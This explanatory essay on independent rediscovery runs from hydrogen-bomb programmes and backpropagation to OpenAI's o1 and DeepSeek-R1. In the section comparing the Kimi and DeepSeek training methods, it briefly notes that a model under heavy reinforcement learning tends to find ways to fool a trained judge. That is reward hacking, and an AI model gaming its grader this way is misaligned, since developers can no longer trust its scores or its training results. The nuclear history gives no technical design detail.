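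Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman made a more direct accusation in a book, claiming that a spy at Los Alamos had given Moscow the secret. Historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). There was also at least one serious security lapse. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret document about the hydrogen bomb on a train, as the American Institute of Physics recounts in *How the Nation's Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared*. The FBI never learned what happened to it.

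Wellerstein and Geist use declassified Soviet files to argue that Soviet scientists discovered the two-stage design independently. They found nothing to suggest that these scientists had any insight into the American design. Even after developing their own, the Soviet scientists weren't sure that the American bombs worked on the same principle. This is strong evidence that the idea came from neither fallout nor a spy, since a team that had learned it from the Americans would have known that the Americans used it.

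The 1954 memo also suggests how the Soviets could have reached the idea on their own, because its sketch reuses their single-stage bomb as part of the new weapon. Wellerstein and Geist add that if spies had supplied the idea, the Soviet security services would have liked to take credit for it, since that would have discredited Sakharov after he became a dissident. This argument is weaker because intelligence services often protect a source long after the event.

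Lev Feoktistov, who worked on the Soviet project, recalled that nobody could say for certain who had thought of the idea. Rumours credited Sakharov, his colleague Yakov Zeldovich, both of them or somebody else. This leaves some room to suspect that the idea came from outside the project, although ideas from group discussions often have no clear author. On the present evidence, the Soviets probably found the two-stage idea independently, though it helped them to know that the Americans had succeeded, and one part of the idea may have come from Fuchs.

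### Why France took longer than China

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, and China tested its first in October 1964. China then took two years and eight months to test a full hydrogen bomb, while France took eight and a half years. Much of this difference comes from when each government decided it wanted one.

In December 1960, almost four years before China's first atomic test, Chinese officials set up a separate group to study hydrogen bomb theory, so that the work would not distract the atomic bomb team. The group grew to nearly 40 people, including Yu Min, the physicist who later found the two-stage idea. After the atomic test, the minister told Premier Zhou Enlai that a hydrogen bomb would probably take another three to five years. Zhou replied that five years was too long, and Mao thought even three was too slow. The ministry merged the two teams in January 1965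 and in February set a deadline of 1968. Meeting it would make China the fastest state to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

In September more than 50 researchers moved to Shanghai and worked in shifts around the clock at a computer. Yu explained his idea to a colleague during a walk on 29 October, and the first calculations on 1 November matched his expectations. In December a deputy minister made Yu's idea the main plan and kept a larger single-stage bomb as a backup. Yu later said that this quick decision had saved the project from delay by the Cultural Revolution, which broke out a few months later.

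The French government, by contrast, didn't give its scientists the money or authority to pursue a hydrogen bomb. The war in Algeria was expensive, and the Defence Ministry wanted simpler warheads for its bombers, missiles and submarines. In 1962 President de Gaulle was not very worried by a forecast that France might test a hydrogen bomb in 1970. By January 1966 he had realised that China might test one first. "Are we going to let the Chinese get ahead of us?" he asked his research minister, and demanded a test by 1968.

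The pressure did some harm. Billaud had worked out part of the answer by late 1965, but his colleagues didn't believe him, and when he couldn't promise quick results, his superiors pushed him out of Limeil. His successor knew little about nuclear physics. Billaud wrote up his proposal in January 1967, and the discussions it started led Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, to the full two-stage idea in early April.

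Carayol described it in a note so brief and modest that he didn't classify it. Hardly anyone followed up the idea. Luc Dagens, who led the theoretical work, thought it must work but carried on with his own designs. Billaud admits that he reacted coolly too.

At a meeting on 4 and 5 September, the scientists decided to test two of Dagens's designs and one of Carayol's the next year. Two weeks later a French military attaché brought information from Sir William Cook, who had directed British research on the hydrogen bomb. The British could tell from the fallout of French tests that the French were on the wrong path. Billaud and Journé think Cook acted with official approval, because Britain wanted de Gaulle to stop blocking its entry to the Common Market. The information was brief, but it matched Carayol's note, and within two days the French had made his design their priority. They tested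 it successfully 11 months later.

Billaud thinks the British hint saved only a month or two. He had a reason to play it down, because he was defending his own and Carayol's contributions against a colleague whom others had credited with the bomb. But Carayol's note came five months before the hint, and the French had already scheduled his design for testing. Cook told them which of their existing ideas was right. That might have mattered more if Dagens's designs had still had priority for staff and computers.

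Outsiders underestimated French progress. On the day of China's full test, UPI's *China says it fires H-bomb* (1967) reported that France was not expected to test a hydrogen device until the early 1970s. Carayol had written his note two months before that report, and France tested its bomb 14 months after it. A leader who watches only a rival's tests or products can easily miss an idea the rival already has on paper.

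### How far knowing that it works helps

Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible gave later states a reason to carry on after failures. Bethe wrote that the American calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up the programme. Chinese researchers had a similar experience in the first half of 1965, when they tried and rejected one approach after another. Their managers revised the plan and kept going, which was easier to justify because other states already had the weapon.

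It helped them much less in choosing an approach. The Chinese and the French both began with approaches that other states had already found inadequate, and both got an important clue from an unexpected computer result. In Shanghai, the programmer Liu Yuqin calculated a yield equivalent to three million tons of TNT, far more than any earlier model had given. She had entered a number wrongly, but her colleagues learned from the mistake which quantity mattered most. At Limeil, Joseph Crozier noticed an effect in his calculations that he couldn't explain. A colleague worked out the cause, and Carayol built his idea on it.

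Bethe described the American breakthrough as "a series of accidents" and thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets had followed a similar course. The later programmes are evidence against that reasoning, because the Chinese and French reached the same idea through accidents of their own. This is probably because a group that runs enough calculations on one problem will eventually come across the clue.

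The time from a political order to the idea was similar in the three states where we can date both. It took 14 months in the United States after President Truman's directive of January 1950, about nine in China after the ministry set its deadline, and 15 in France after de Gaulle's demand. The Americans had no proof that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but they were about as quick as the Chinese and the French, who did. The comparison is rough, because all three had done earlier work, and the Americans had done eight years of it. Still, it suggests that for most of the long gaps, states had too few people working on the problem or had not made it a priority. French scientists, for example, had known for more than a decade that the weapon worked when de Gaulle made his demand.

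## Backpropagation and other duplicated ideas in machine learning

Developers use backpropagation to train almost every modern neural network. Nobody kept the method secret, yet between 1970 and 1985 at least five people or teams worked out backpropagation or something very close to it, mostly without knowing of one another. Engineers had been using much the same mathematics since about 1960 to find the best way to steer rockets and aircraft.

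### How backpropagation works

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations that depend on its weights. Training one is difficult because a weight near the start of the chain affects the output only through the later calculations, so it's hard to tell how much that weight contributed to an error.

Take a network with one input and two weights, a and b. It multiplies the input by a to get a middle value, then multiplies that by b to get the output. Suppose the input is 2, a is 0.5, b is 3 and the right answer is 1.

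1. **Forward pass.** The middle value is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output is 3 × 1 = 3.
2. **Error.** The output is 2 too high. A common measure of error is half the square of the difference, which is ½ × 2² = 2.
3. **Backward pass.** The chain rule of calculus says that when one quantity affects another through a third, we multiply the two rates of change. The error changes at a rate of 2 as the output rises. The output changes at a rate of 1 (the middle value) as b rises, so the rate for b is 2 × 1 = 2. The output changes at a rate of 3 as the middle value rises, so the rate for the middle value is 2 × 3 = 6. The middle value changes at a rate of 2 (the input) as a rises, so the rate for a is 6 × 2 = 12.
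4. **Weight update.** Each weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error, here 0.01 times its rate. So a falls to 0.38 and b to 2.98.

With the new weights the output is about 2.26, and the error has fallen from 2 to 0.80. Repeating the steps brings the output closer to 1.

The backward pass saves computation because the 6 can be reused for any number of earlier weights. One pass therefore gives the rates for the whole network, with about as much computation as running it forwards. The obvious alternative, nudging each weight separately and measuring the effect, takes one extra run per weight for every update. For NETtalk, a well-known network of the 1980s, that would have meant 18,629 extra runs each time.

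Practical networks also pass each middle value through a curve, because otherwise two layers could do no more than one. The chain rule then multiplies by the slope of the curve. Most early researchers used artificial neurons whose output jumped from 0 to 1. The slope of that output is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the backward pass gives zeros.

### Who discovered it, and what they lacked

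| Discoverer | Date | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson and other control engineers | 1960–62 | A way to trace a final cost back through each stage of a process | A link to neural networks |
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | The general, efficient method, with computer code | A link to neural networks, and readers |
| Paul Werbos | About 1971; thesis 1974; neural network paper 1981, printed 1982 | The method and the idea of training networks with it | An audience |
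| David Rumelhart, then Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | 1982; published 1986 | The method and persuasive experiments | Knowledge of the earlier work |
| David Parker | 1985 | The method for neural networks | Wide readership |
| Yann LeCun | 1985 | A closely related method | Wide readership, since he published in French |

The discoverers started from different problems. Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. Werbos, at Harvard, was trying to turn Freud's theory of emotional energy into mathematics, as he recalled in an interview quoted in the essay *backstory of backpropagation*. Freud had supposed that if A causes B, an emotional charge on B flows back to A in proportion to the strength of the link. Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, was trying to extend a rule for training a single layer. He treated his neurons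 as linear, worked out the rule for that case, and then restored the nonlinearity.

These different routes are good evidence that the discoveries were independent. Rumelhart said he had no idea that Werbos had worked on the problem. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of ways to make computers calculate derivatives, Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after its own discovery, and few people appreciated Werbos's work until Parker found it. Rumelhart did have one hint, though he thought it unprincipled. In 1962 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had described a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" that relied on rules of thumb and did not calculate slopes.

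Werbos rediscovered Linnainmaa's method about one year later if we trust Werbos's memory, or four years later if we count only his thesis. Rumelhart followed eight to eleven years after Werbos. On a strict test, the control engineers who worked ten years before Linnainmaa probably shouldn't count as the first discoverers, because their methods dealt with processes that run through a series of stages, while Linnainmaa's handled any network of calculations.

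### The dispute over credit

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that popular accounts credit the wrong people. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), an online post, he wrote that he had checked the original papers from the 1960s and 1970s and talked to pioneers of the method. His survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits Linnainmaa with the first explicit description of the efficient method for arbitrary networks, and Werbos with the first application to neural networks, in 1981. It treats the discussion of this application in Werbos's 1974 thesis as preliminary.

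Hinton doesn't dispute the main claim. In a reply quoted by the news site Synced (2020), he called press reports crediting him with the invention "completely wrong" and said this was a rare case of an academic feeling he had received too much credit. Rumelhart defended his group by saying that it had found the method and also "realized what we could do with" it. The essay on the backstory makes a related objection to Linnainmaa's claim. His thesis was in Finnish, hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s, and it had no visible influence on neural network research. The essay favours Werbos, who was both early and influential.

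Schmidhuber's chronology seems sound, and the replies mostly concern influence. Who had the idea first is the right question for measuring rediscovery, because a thesis that nobody reads still proves that someone had it. Influence matters more for explaining when the field changed, and the 1986 paper has the best claim to influence.

### Why an available idea lay unused

At least one capable team wanted something like backpropagation from the start. In the early 1960s, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford could train a single layer by following the slope of the error, but they spent years trying to train two layers and gave up. Widrow later said they would have given their "eye teeth" for such a method. They used neurons that switched sharply between two values, and it didn't occur to them to use smooth ones. Control engineers had the mathematics at the time but no reason to apply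 it to neurons.

Smooth neurons also looked wrong. Werbos recalled taking the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who told him that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and that nobody would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists. By Werbos's account, Larry Ho, a member of his thesis committee who had written a standard textbook on control with Bryson, doubted that the method would work, and the committee later objected that it was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. Werbos was recalling this about twenty years later and had an obvious interest in the story. But Hinton said he had doubted the method too. When Rumelhart showed him backpropagation in 1982, Hinton explained why he thought it would fail and went back to a method of his own. When he wanted to try it more than a year later, none of his students would program it, so he did it himself over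 a weekend.

The idea was also hard to look up. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls the wider technique, automatic differentiation, "perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature". Control engineers knew the backward calculation as the adjoint method, and Werbos called his version "dynamic feedback", so a psychologist searching for ways to train neurons would have found neither.

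Minsky blamed the neglect of backpropagation on computing power, saying in 1991 that it typically needed 100,000 repetitions and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. This explains why nobody trained large networks then, but it is a poor explanation for neglecting the method altogether. Werbos used backpropagation in the early 1970s to save computing time, because the standard technique for fitting his model of political change was too slow.

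Later progress depended more on data and hardware. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used backpropagation to train a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and it won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Neither the photo collection nor the graphics chips they used existed in 1986.

So backpropagation was rediscovered within four years of Linnainmaa's work, but it took some forty years to dominate the field. Someone who had hidden it in 1970 would have lost exclusivity by 1974 and gained very little in the meantime, much as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography. Once interest in neural networks revived, Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun all discovered the method between 1982 and 1985. The years of neglect are therefore a poor guide to how long a company could keep a method to itself when its rivals want it and already have the machines to run it.

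### Variational autoencoders

By the 2010s machine learning had many more researchers, and they usually posted their papers online before a journal or conference accepted them. Some of the resulting duplicate discoveries appeared only weeks apart.

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted a paper on what we now call the variational autoencoder on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted essentially the same method on 16 January 2014, 27 days later.

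An autoencoder compresses an input, such as a photograph, into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The variational kind gives each input a range of possible codes, described by an average and a spread, and picks one at random. After training, one can feed it a fresh random code and get a new picture. But a random choice interrupts backpropagation, because it has no slope. Both teams got round this by drawing the randomness separately:

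code = average + spread × noise

If the average is 2, the spread 0.5 and the noise 1, the code is 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. With the same noise, raising the average by 0.1 raises the code by exactly 0.1, so the backward pass can go through the average and the spread and skip the noise.

Twenty-seven days is very little time to read a paper, develop the mathematics, run the experiments and write them up. Kingma and Welling also describe the other team's work as independent in their revised paper. Neither team needed a leak, since both were trying to combine neural networks with the same established theory of probability. The teams could have had the idea several months apart, and DeepMind's team could have had it first.

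### Speculative decoding

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to run once for each. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single run. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google posted the method on 30 November 2022. Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind posted theirs on 2 February 2023, 64 days later.

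The checking rule keeps the small model from lowering the quality of the text. Suppose the small model gives "cat" and "dog" a 50% chance each, while the large model would give them 30% and 70%. The small model drafts "cat" half the time, and the rule accepts 30/50, or 60%, of those drafts, so "cat" appears 30% of the time. The rule replaces the rejected drafts with "dog" and accepts every draft of "dog", so "dog" appears 70% of the time and both words match the large model's odds.

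If each drafted token has a chance α of acceptance and the draft is k tokens long, one run of the large model yields on average

(1 − α^(k+1))/(1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and k = 5 this is about 3.7. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives the formula, prints 3.4, the value for k = 4.) Drafting takes time as well, and the guide puts the actual speed-up at two to three times.

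The two versions are functionally equivalent, and later researchers treat them as one. *Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling* (2024), for instance, describes a single procedure and attributes it to both papers. The two teams probably worked independently, though this is less certain than for the autoencoders. Google's paper had been public for two months when DeepMind's appeared, and both teams worked for Alphabet, so people could have talked. But DeepMind's paper describes the work as concurrent and independent, and the team had tested the method on a model with 70 billion weights, which would have been hard to plan, run and write up in two months.

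Both teams could also draw on the same published ideas. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) traces the general trick of starting work before knowing whether it will be needed to a 1985 computing paper. *SpecExec* (2024) groups both methods with a 2018 technique by Mitchell Stern and colleagues for predicting several tokens at once. By 2022 large language models had become expensive to run, which gave many engineers a reason to combine these ideas.

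### Counting concurrent work

Conferences have had to make rules for such cases. The International Conference on Machine Learning's *Peer-review Ethics* doesn't require authors to discuss work that became public less than two months before the submission deadline, and treats that work as independent. The rule is meant to make reviewing fair. It doesn't establish whether the authors had read the other paper or how often such overlap occurs.

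No published count reliably measures how often machine learning researchers duplicate one another's discoveries. The nearest attempt appears to be Huang (2026), *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, which analysed 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. Huang used the kind of citation map that Kim and colleagues had developed for physics and found 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year that lay very close together. Removing pairs with a shared author, too few citations or no clear topic left 162. Four of these pairs had both papers on the same topic, and Huang confirmed one of the four as a simultaneous discovery.

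Huang concluded that simultaneous discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics, perhaps because early online posting lets a second team cite the first instead of appearing alongside it. The method can't support that conclusion because it rejects any pair in which one paper cites the other, whereas Kim and colleagues identified their 34 independent cases because the authors acknowledged their rivals. Huang's test would reject Kingma and Welling's paper and DeepMind's paper on speculative decoding for the same reason. The count also misses rivals who published at different conferences.

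It can also err in the other direction. The one confirmed pair is a paper on learning which lengths matter when a robot fits objects together and a benchmark for safe robot hands. Judging by their titles, these are not the same discovery. Of the 162 pairs, 115 passed the citation check although at most four shared a topic, so the check can't distinguish a duplicated idea from two papers that interest the same readers.

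There is no good count of rediscoveries, and the well-known pairs make short gaps seem more common than they are, because publication prevents the slower rediscoveries. Suppose 1,000 ideas each have a 20% yearly chance of rediscovery. About 37 would be rediscovered within two months, and these would become the famous pairs. If the first discovery were kept secret, a typical idea from the same thousand would go about three years before someone else found it.

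## Reasoning models: how long one laboratory's method stayed its own

Most duplicated ideas in machine learning come from open research, where publication soon ends the race. Reasoning models are a rare case in which a frontier laboratory kept an important method secret and we can roughly date what happened next. OpenAI seems to have had a new way of training language models to reason by late 2023. It kept quiet for about ten months, then released a product that used the method but did not explain the details. Four months later two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released models that did much the same job and published their methods.

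### Learning from answers that turn out right

Language models solve hard problems more often if they first write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers used to get it by asking for it or by training the model on worked examples. With reinforcement learning, the developer lets the model attempt a problem many times, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely.

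Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe DeepSeek's version:

1. The developer chooses a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a number for an answer or a programming task with test cases.
2. The model writes a group of answers, each with its own working. DeepSeek used 16 per question.
3. The program gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
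4. Training makes the text of the better answers more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

Nobody grades the working. A habit such as checking a calculation twice spreads because attempts that include it succeed more often.

The method compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage Aᵢ is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

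Suppose the model writes four answers, and the first and last are right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

If only one answer in sixteen is right, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, which gives the right answer an advantage of about 3.9. A rare success on a hard question therefore counts for more than a routine success on an easy one. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, none has an advantage over the others. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which used a later variant of the method, discarded such groups.

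During an update, the method multiplies each answer's advantage by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, so the total rises when good answers become more likely. It limits how much a single update can gain this way and subtracts a penalty if the model drifts too far from an earlier copy of itself. Without this limit and penalty, a few lucky answers could change the model too much.

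The main advantage of the group comparison is that it uses fewer computing resources. The usual earlier method trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict from a half-finished answer how good the finished one would be. That network takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is hard to make when the only reward comes at the end. The group comparison uses the group's mean reward instead of this prediction, so it doesn't need the second network.

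DeepSeek tried the method without any worked examples on a model called R1-Zero. Training started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, and ran for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempted answers. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer during training, and the word "wait" became more frequent as it learned to go back over its steps.

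R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same examination, so R1-Zero had already achieved nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

On 23 November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a breakthrough, and the project's name, Q*, soon became famous. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that the full o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, then the company's main model.

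DeepSeek and Moonshot released R1 and Kimi k1.5 on the same day, 20 January 2025, as the podcaster Nathan Labenz noted in *Emergency Pod* that week. DeepSeek had already put a preview version of R1 on its website on 20 November 2024. The length of the gap depends on where we start and stop counting:

| Counting from | To DeepSeek's preview | To R1 and Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First press report of Q*, 23 November 2023 | 12 months | 14 months |
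| Release of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 69 days | 130 days |

The first row gives our closest estimate of the rediscovery gap, but both of its dates are uncertain. OpenAI may have made the discovery well before the press heard of it. It also hasn't published a technical history connecting Q* to o1, so Q* may have been an early result that still needed a lot of work. DeepSeek must have had a working method for some time before it released a preview. The true gap could be several months shorter or longer than a year.

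The two models performed about equally well in mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, and o1 scored 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 led by 77.3% to 71.5%. Each company ran its own tests, so these differences don't mean much. But by January OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, so it still had a better model when it was no longer the only company with the method.

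All of these scores are now of historical interest, since OpenAI has retired o1-preview from its API and marked o1 as deprecated.

### What OpenAI's announcement gave away

OpenAI disclosed in September 2024 that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought. Its charts showed that scores rose steadily with more of this training, and also rose when the finished model spent longer on each problem. OpenAI mentioned some of the resulting behaviors, such as breaking a hard step into easier ones and changing approach when stuck, but it didn't disclose the algorithm or the training questions. Users saw only a summary of the chain of thought, and OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons for hiding the original.

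Its researchers then discussed the model publicly. In October three of them gave a talk, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, on OpenAI's forum about how reinforcement learning had developed the model's reasoning. Others appeared on an investment firm's podcast, in the episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. The podcast's introduction describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories.

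If that is right, rivals already wanted what OpenAI had, and several had the staff and computers to look for it. Yet none released a comparable model in the ten months between the first report of Q* and o1-preview. One of them may have had such a model and kept it private too.

Rivals learned from the announcement both that it could be done and what the general approach was. Wolfe's *Demystifying Reasoning Models* lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as another model that followed o1. It came out in December 2024, a month before R1.

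*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares such bursts of imitation to the "four minute mile", because once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others put real effort into it. The essay also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing within seven months, even though DeepMind had released limited information.

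The comparison suggests that about half a year is a reasonable guess for how long a capable team needs to reproduce a success it has seen in public. But both examples are famous because somebody succeeded quickly, and nobody has listed the closed AI products that rivals tried and failed to reproduce.

### What DeepSeek already had

DeepSeek had published the group-relative formula seven months before o1-preview. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) used it to raise a seven-billion-weight model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain was useful, but few readers would have seen it as the start of a new kind of model.

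R1-Zero used the same formula and gained 62 points on a different exam, but much else had changed. The base model was far larger, answers could run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the team trained the model without first showing it worked examples. Guo and colleagues argue that a large pretrained model already has most of the necessary potential, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

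If they are right, DeepSeek had nearly all of the method in February 2024. It still needed a strong enough base model, which it was building anyway, and a good reason to spend heavily on this kind of training, which OpenAI's announcement provided.

The dates also suggest that DeepSeek was already working towards a reasoning model before September. Epoch AI assumes that a company which instantly understood a rival's new method would still need about three months for a training run. If so, a team starting from nothing on 12 September would have had less than six weeks to work out the method before starting the run that led to R1. DeepSeek's preview came even sooner, after 69 days. This isn't proof, because reinforcement learning on an existing model can take less time than training a model from scratch.

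R1 was therefore not an independent discovery like Leibniz's calculus, because OpenAI had already said which approach it used. It was closer to the later hydrogen bombs, although DeepSeek had a much better hint than the Chinese physicists who searched old newspapers. It is unknown how long OpenAI would have remained the only laboratory with the method if it had not announced it. In the ten months before the announcement, no rival showed that it had the method, even though DeepSeek had published one of the main ingredients early in that period.

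### The accusation of copying

Days after the release of R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using this technique, called distillation, to build competing models.

In an appendix to a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek claims that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding such answers during the last phase of that training, but outsiders can't check this without the data. The statement also covers only the base model, not the readable examples that DeepSeek added when it turned R1-Zero into R1.

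Even if the accusation is true, copying would not explain most of R1-Zero's ability well. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, so rivals had no full record of its reasoning to train on. GPT-4o's answers were available, but GPT-4o solved only about one AIME problem in ten, and a model that imitated it would be unlikely to reach R1-Zero's 78%. R1-Zero also scored just 15.6% when reinforcement learning began, and an ability copied beforehand should have been visible by then.

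Copied text could have helped in a less direct way. Reinforcement learning works only if the model gets some answers right by itself, because a group of answers that are all wrong gives it nothing to learn from. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base had seen a great deal of written reasoning, which let it produce plausible attempts. If some of that reasoning came from OpenAI's models, OpenAI unintentionally made the later training easier and may have helped DeepSeek reach its result sooner, but the outputs of OpenAI's models didn't contain the method. Many other developers have since adopted the method, which they would have had little reason to do if R1's success had come from copied answers.

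### How far the two Chinese methods agreed

*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) described Moonshot's method at almost the same time as DeepSeek published its own. At their core, both methods had the model write several answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the group's mean, without using a second network to judge half-finished answers. Neither used tree search, in which a program explores many possible next steps and keeps the most promising, as AlphaGo does when choosing a move.

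They differed in the engineering:

- Moonshot first trained its model on worked examples, which DeepSeek had left out for R1-Zero.
- It used a different update rule, based on a technique called mirror descent, which penalises the model for moving too far from its previous version.
- It discouraged needlessly long answers, while DeepSeek let them grow.
- For mathematics it trained a model to judge whether an answer was right. DeepSeek avoided trained judges for such questions, because a model under heavy training tends to find ways to fool them.

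This looks like a good example of functional equivalence. Two teams made different choices and both succeeded, which suggests that the details were not very important.

Du and colleagues cite OpenAI for the idea, so both companies had the same hint, and Moonshot's researchers could also have read DeepSeek's formula in early 2024. The pair therefore don't count as two independent discoveries of OpenAI's method. Their agreement does show that, by late 2024, a competent team with this hint and a strong base model didn't need OpenAI's recipe. It is still unclear whether either company's recipe resembles OpenAI's.

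### What insiders know before everyone else

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to estimate how far employees of AI companies are ahead of outsiders. He judged that he would learn as much from joining a frontier laboratory as from seeing about 2.5 months into the future.

The figure is Shlegeris's own judgement, and he is unsure of it. He writes that laboratory employees he asked gave similar answers, but he did not run a proper survey. He is also a well-connected outsider who hears a lot of gossip, so the difference would be larger for most people. He was asking about information that helps make AI safe, not information that would help a rival build a better model.

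The estimate is consistent with a secret that lasted ten months, because it is an average over everything an employee learns, and most of that soon becomes public when the company releases a product or somebody talks. Shlegeris names o1 as one of the exceptions, and dates the secret from November 2023 because Q* existed by then. He suspects that laboratories now have fewer secrets of this size, though he expects the information gap to widen if AI starts doing much of the research.

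He also passes on a rumour that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If so, OpenAI didn't realise how valuable its secret was. A company can't easily find out whether its rivals have made the same discovery, since asking would reveal its own.

His other example concerns a result known as Chinchilla, after the model DeepMind built to test it. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly

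6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training text

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the size of a model must halve the amount of text used to train it. In 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text, and that model size and the amount of text should grow together. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this.

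He gives no dates or sources, so this too is one author's account. If he is right, three laboratories knew of a result credited in print to DeepMind alone. They may not have discovered it independently, since Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and could have taken the knowledge with them, or the rumour could have spread between employees. It is still a plausible example of how secrecy makes multiple discovery look rarer than it is, because somebody apparently found the result first and said nothing, and the later discoverer got the credit.

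### The search for a "secret sauce"

If laboratories have valuable secrets, some of them should get better results than others from the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test with multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Then they fitted the equation

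log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y is the natural logarithm of y/(1 − y). The period effect captures progress that the whole field shares, and the developer effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected for their compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

A developer effect is easier to interpret as the multiple of compute that would have raised the score by the same amount, which is 10 to the power of (developer effect/0.79). DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 is equivalent to about 2.3 times the compute, and Microsoft's effect of 1.41 to about 60 times. These factors are relative to small developers, so a small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to match its scores. By the same calculation, shared progress made everyone's compute 7.5 times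 as effective over the period.

At the frontier, these advantages were small compared with the growth in compute. GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period, used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best at the beginning. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute.

Methods mattered much more away from the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell about fiftyfold, with shared progress and company advantages contributing about equally. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release dates, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Either companies don't apply their best methods to every model, or efficiency depends a good deal on what each model is for and how its training run happens to turn out.

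Secrets may still matter at the frontier, because a difference in methods could easily decide which of two laboratories with similar compute has the better model. The 80–90% figure comes from models released about 19 months apart, with a 5,000-fold difference in compute. Direct competitors releasing models in the same month are much closer in compute. In the fitted equation, doubling the compute adds about 0.24 to the log-odds, while the effects for Microsoft and DeepSeek differ by 1.1.

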